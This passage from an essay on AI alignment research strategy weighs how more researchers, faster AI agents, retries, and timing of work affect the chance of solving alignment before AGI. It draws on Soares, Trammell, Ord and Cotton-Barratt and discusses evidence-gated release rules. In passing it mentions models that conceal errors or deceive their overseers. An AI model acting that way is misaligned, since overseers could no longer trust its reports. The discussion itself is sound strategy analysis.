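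That version exaggerates, as Soares admits, because some paths are shorter than others. Suppose that each path takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely. One path takes 30 years on average, but the shortest of ten takes about 14. Ten times as many researchers therefore cut the wait by more than half, though adding more can't get it below ten years.

One person replied to Soares that his examples came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineers can divide their work, as rapid technical progress in wartime shows. The answer was that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem with a clear specification, and that large teams become useful once somebody has worked out how to solve it in principle. The disagreement is about whether the central idea is still missing. Anyone who thinks it is should expect additional researchers to bring the date of success forward much less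 than someone who thinks current methods mostly need refinement.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains that AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the others know, and they can share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work at once.

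But the increase has a limit. Trammell compares research to doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Some steps in AI experiments also have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but each experiment gets shorter only if the chips or methods improve. Copies of one model also tend to share biases. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. A mild version of this problem appeared in the 2026 experiments with automated alignment researchers, where agents without assigned directions settled on similar ideas.

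The other change is that agents can finish a chain of steps faster. Nobody can divide such a chain among a thousand workers, but one worker who thinks ten times faster finishes it sooner. In his 25-year blocks, Soares assumes human speed, and partly human lifetimes, since he expects some fields to wait for a new generation. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, whose last stretch took about six weeks, is evidence that deep theoretical work no longer has to take decades. It is weaker evidence about alignment theory, because researchers there haven't agreed on a statement that a computer could check.

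So the half of the work that nobody could speed up in the earlier example consists of steps that take calendar time whoever does them, such as long training runs, watching how a model behaves over months, and people deciding whether to trust a result. It isn't simply Soares's serial half. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period and measuring when extra agents stop helping. Running that experiment on alignment problems would replace one of the invented inputs with a measured one.

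### More time or more attempts

Some people think we should worry about whether researchers can learn from failed attempts, rather than how many years they have. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, from the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that people would probably manage to align artificial superintelligence (ASI) with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but would very likely settle on a wrong answer with 300 years and no chance to see what happens when an AI becomes radically smarter.

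In astronomy, for example, scholars believed for centuries that the sun went round the earth, until Galileo's telescope showed moons circling Jupiter. The evidence that exposes a mistake about alignment could be an AI that kills everyone, and Bowkis and colleagues also warn that such evidence may come too late.

If researchers can mistake a false solution for a real one, that undermines every estimate based on effort. Cotton-Barratt's model, for example, assumes that people recognise success when they reach it. A field that accepts a false solution stops looking, so extra years don't help.

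Jan Leike takes nearly the opposite view. "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models," he told Transformer. Companies release a series of models, each somewhat stronger than the last, and can learn from the failures of each. Garriga-Alonso hopes that each aligned model will help to supervise its successor, which is close to the "alignment escape velocity" described in a reply to Soares.

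Both sides agree that retries are valuable but disagree about whether researchers will get any at the capability level that matters. That depends on how much stronger each model is than the last, which AI companies partly decide. A pause between models could therefore help more than the same number of months added at the end, because researchers could use it to find out what went wrong with a system they could still control.

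### What to do early and what to leave

More than a decade ago, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked how the value of a unit of work depends on when someone does it. His main reason to wait was nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the less people know about its form, so early work may go into the wrong problem, or into one that later tools would make easy. He thought specific research done then could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

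Other work is more useful when done early. Correcting a field's direction early prevents more misdirected work. Training improves a researcher's work for the rest of their career, and an hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. Ord therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, and leaving most technical work until later.

Ord gave serial depth, his term for work that needs a long succession of stages, as a reason to start technical work sooner. But he was less certain of this than of anything else on his list. The business examples he knew of suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most, far less than Soares's 25 years.

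Ord expected about 25 to 35 years before most of the risk from AI. On the 2026 Metaculus forecasts, only one to four years may remain, so his reasoning now favours technical work over recruitment. His point about nearsightedness has also held up. Nobody had built a large language model when he wrote, so research on a particular design for AGI would have applied to today's systems only by luck.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added a reason to prepare for early AGI even if it is unlikely. If AGI comes late, many people will have worked on safety by then. If it comes early, few will have, so each of them matters more. On the logarithmic model, an extra unit of work raises the chance of success in proportion to 1/r, where r is the total work that the problem will ever receive. The value of work aimed at early AGI, relative to late AGI, is then

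(pₑ / pₗ) × (nₑ / nₗ) × (rₗ / rₑ)

Here e stands for early (within 20 years) and l for late (20 to 70 years away), p is the probability of each case, and n measures how relevant today's work will turn out to be. The median estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. These multiply to 3.3, so work on the less likely case was about three times as valuable.

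A second version assumed that work today attracts more work tomorrow, which helps the late case because there is more time for growth. This reversed the result, making work on late AGI about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AGI. The individual estimates varied so much that the first formula gives 0.12 with the lowest ones and 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded that the two kinds of work were of broadly similar value, so people shouldn't ignore either. He also thought that the models gave weak support for more work on early AGI, and that people might be investing too little in it.

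### Planning around a date

The simplest plan, which is to choose a year for AGI and work backwards, ignores how uncertain that year is. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, March 2026) illustrates this with a probability distribution from Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AGI soon. His distribution implied a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later still. Under this distribution, a plan built around the most likely term would have about a 65% chance of targeting the wrong one.

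*AI Risk timelines* (Colbourn, 2026) argues that the deadline should be the date by which there is a 10% chance of AGI, not a 50% chance, because the stakes are so high. Colbourn put that date in 2026. The 10% threshold makes sense for a treaty that has to be in force before the danger arrives.

In the version of Apart's calculation with AGI centred on 2040, there is a 10% chance of AGI by 2027 and only a 16% chance of an alignment solution by then. Anyone who treats 2027 as the deadline has to drop nearly every project that could produce a solution in the 2030s, even though there is a 90% chance that AGI comes after 2027 and about a 50% chance that it comes after the 2030s.

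Work planned around too late a date won't be ready when people need it. If the date is too early, researchers will have spent years on quick fixes, and the public may stop listening. Ord expects some people to stop listening in 2027, because so many heard of the scenario *AI 2027* and took its title as a prediction.

### Spreading the bets

Ord instead proposes planning for the whole range of possible dates. His median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive before then, so writing one keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. The same reasoning applies to founding a research field or finishing a doctorate.

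In an interview with Robert Wiblin in July 2026, Ord recommended that people specialise, with some preparing for AGI next year and others for AGI after 2040. He thinks it is a mistake to treat one date as certain and have everyone prepare for it.

Cotton-Barratt's model also supports trying a variety of approaches. Suppose that one approach to alignment has had 1,000 researcher-years and another only ten, and that each could need up to 1,000 times its past effort. Ten more researcher-years would give the neglected approach a 10% chance of success and the popular one about 0.14%. Even if the neglected approach has only a one-in-twenty chance of being workable at all, the extra years would add more than three times as much to the chance of success there as they would in the popular approach.

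Much of a portfolio will be wasted, whichever date proves right. If AGI arrives in 2028, the doctorates begun in 2026 won't have helped, and if it arrives in 2045, the emergency measures of 2027 will look unnecessary. Dividing researchers among many projects can also leave teams too small to finish anything. And a portfolio protects only against errors that its projects don't share. If twenty projects all assume that people will notice when a model deceives them, they could all fail if that assumption is wrong.

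### Waiting for evidence instead of a date

Some decisions don't need a forecast, because people can tie them to a result. A company could wait to release a model until its lie detector passes a stated test, whether that happens in 2027 or 2035. The moratorium on superintelligence that Ord describes in the interview with Wiblin is similar. It would continue until somebody makes a convincing case for lifting it, whereas a pause ends by default. OpenAI's promise to slow or stop work that it can't make safe enough is a looser commitment of the same kind.

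This is close to the small, checkable policy changes that Popper recommended. An evidence rule applies the same idea to AI development. It requires only conditional forecasts, such as "if this training works, the model will stop concealing its errors", which people can check fairly soon.

Releasing a model only after its alignment method passes a test can be much safer than releasing it on a fixed date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 35% chance of having a working alignment method by 2030. If it releases its model in 2030 regardless, there is a 65% chance that it releases a model without a working method. Now suppose that it releases the model only if the method passes a test, which 90% of working methods and 20% of useless ones pass. The chance of releasing a model without a working method falls to 0.65 × 20%, or 13%, but there is a 3.5% chance that the company holds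 back a model whose method works.

But a company under pressure may keep trying new methods until one passes. If it tries five useless methods and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. This raises the overall chance of a bad release back to 44%. The rule has to limit the number of attempts or use a fresh test each time, and someone other than the company should hold the test.

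Popper's method also works only if people can survive their mistakes. Nobody may be able to recall a superintelligence the way a government can repeal a bad law, so the objection from *If Anyone Builds It* applies fully here. The evidence has to come from weaker systems, and somebody has to judge whether it still holds for the next, more capable one. That judgement is safer, though still not certain, when each system is only slightly more capable than the last.

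Waiting has drawbacks too. If the solution is far away, or the test is impossible to pass, people go without the model's benefits, and a less careful company may release its own model first. Wiblin adds in his summary of the interview that a moratorium could let computing power accumulate while many developers wait just below the limit, ready to race as soon as it is lifted. But Ord also thinks a moratorium might become normal and grow easier to maintain.

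Rules that make a decision wait for evidence work best when the decision can be put off, like a release, and are much less useful for deciding when to start research. A laboratory that waits for proof of danger before starting a five-year research programme won't have results until five years after the proof. It therefore needs a rough probability for each date, even if the distribution is wide, to decide which programmes to start now.
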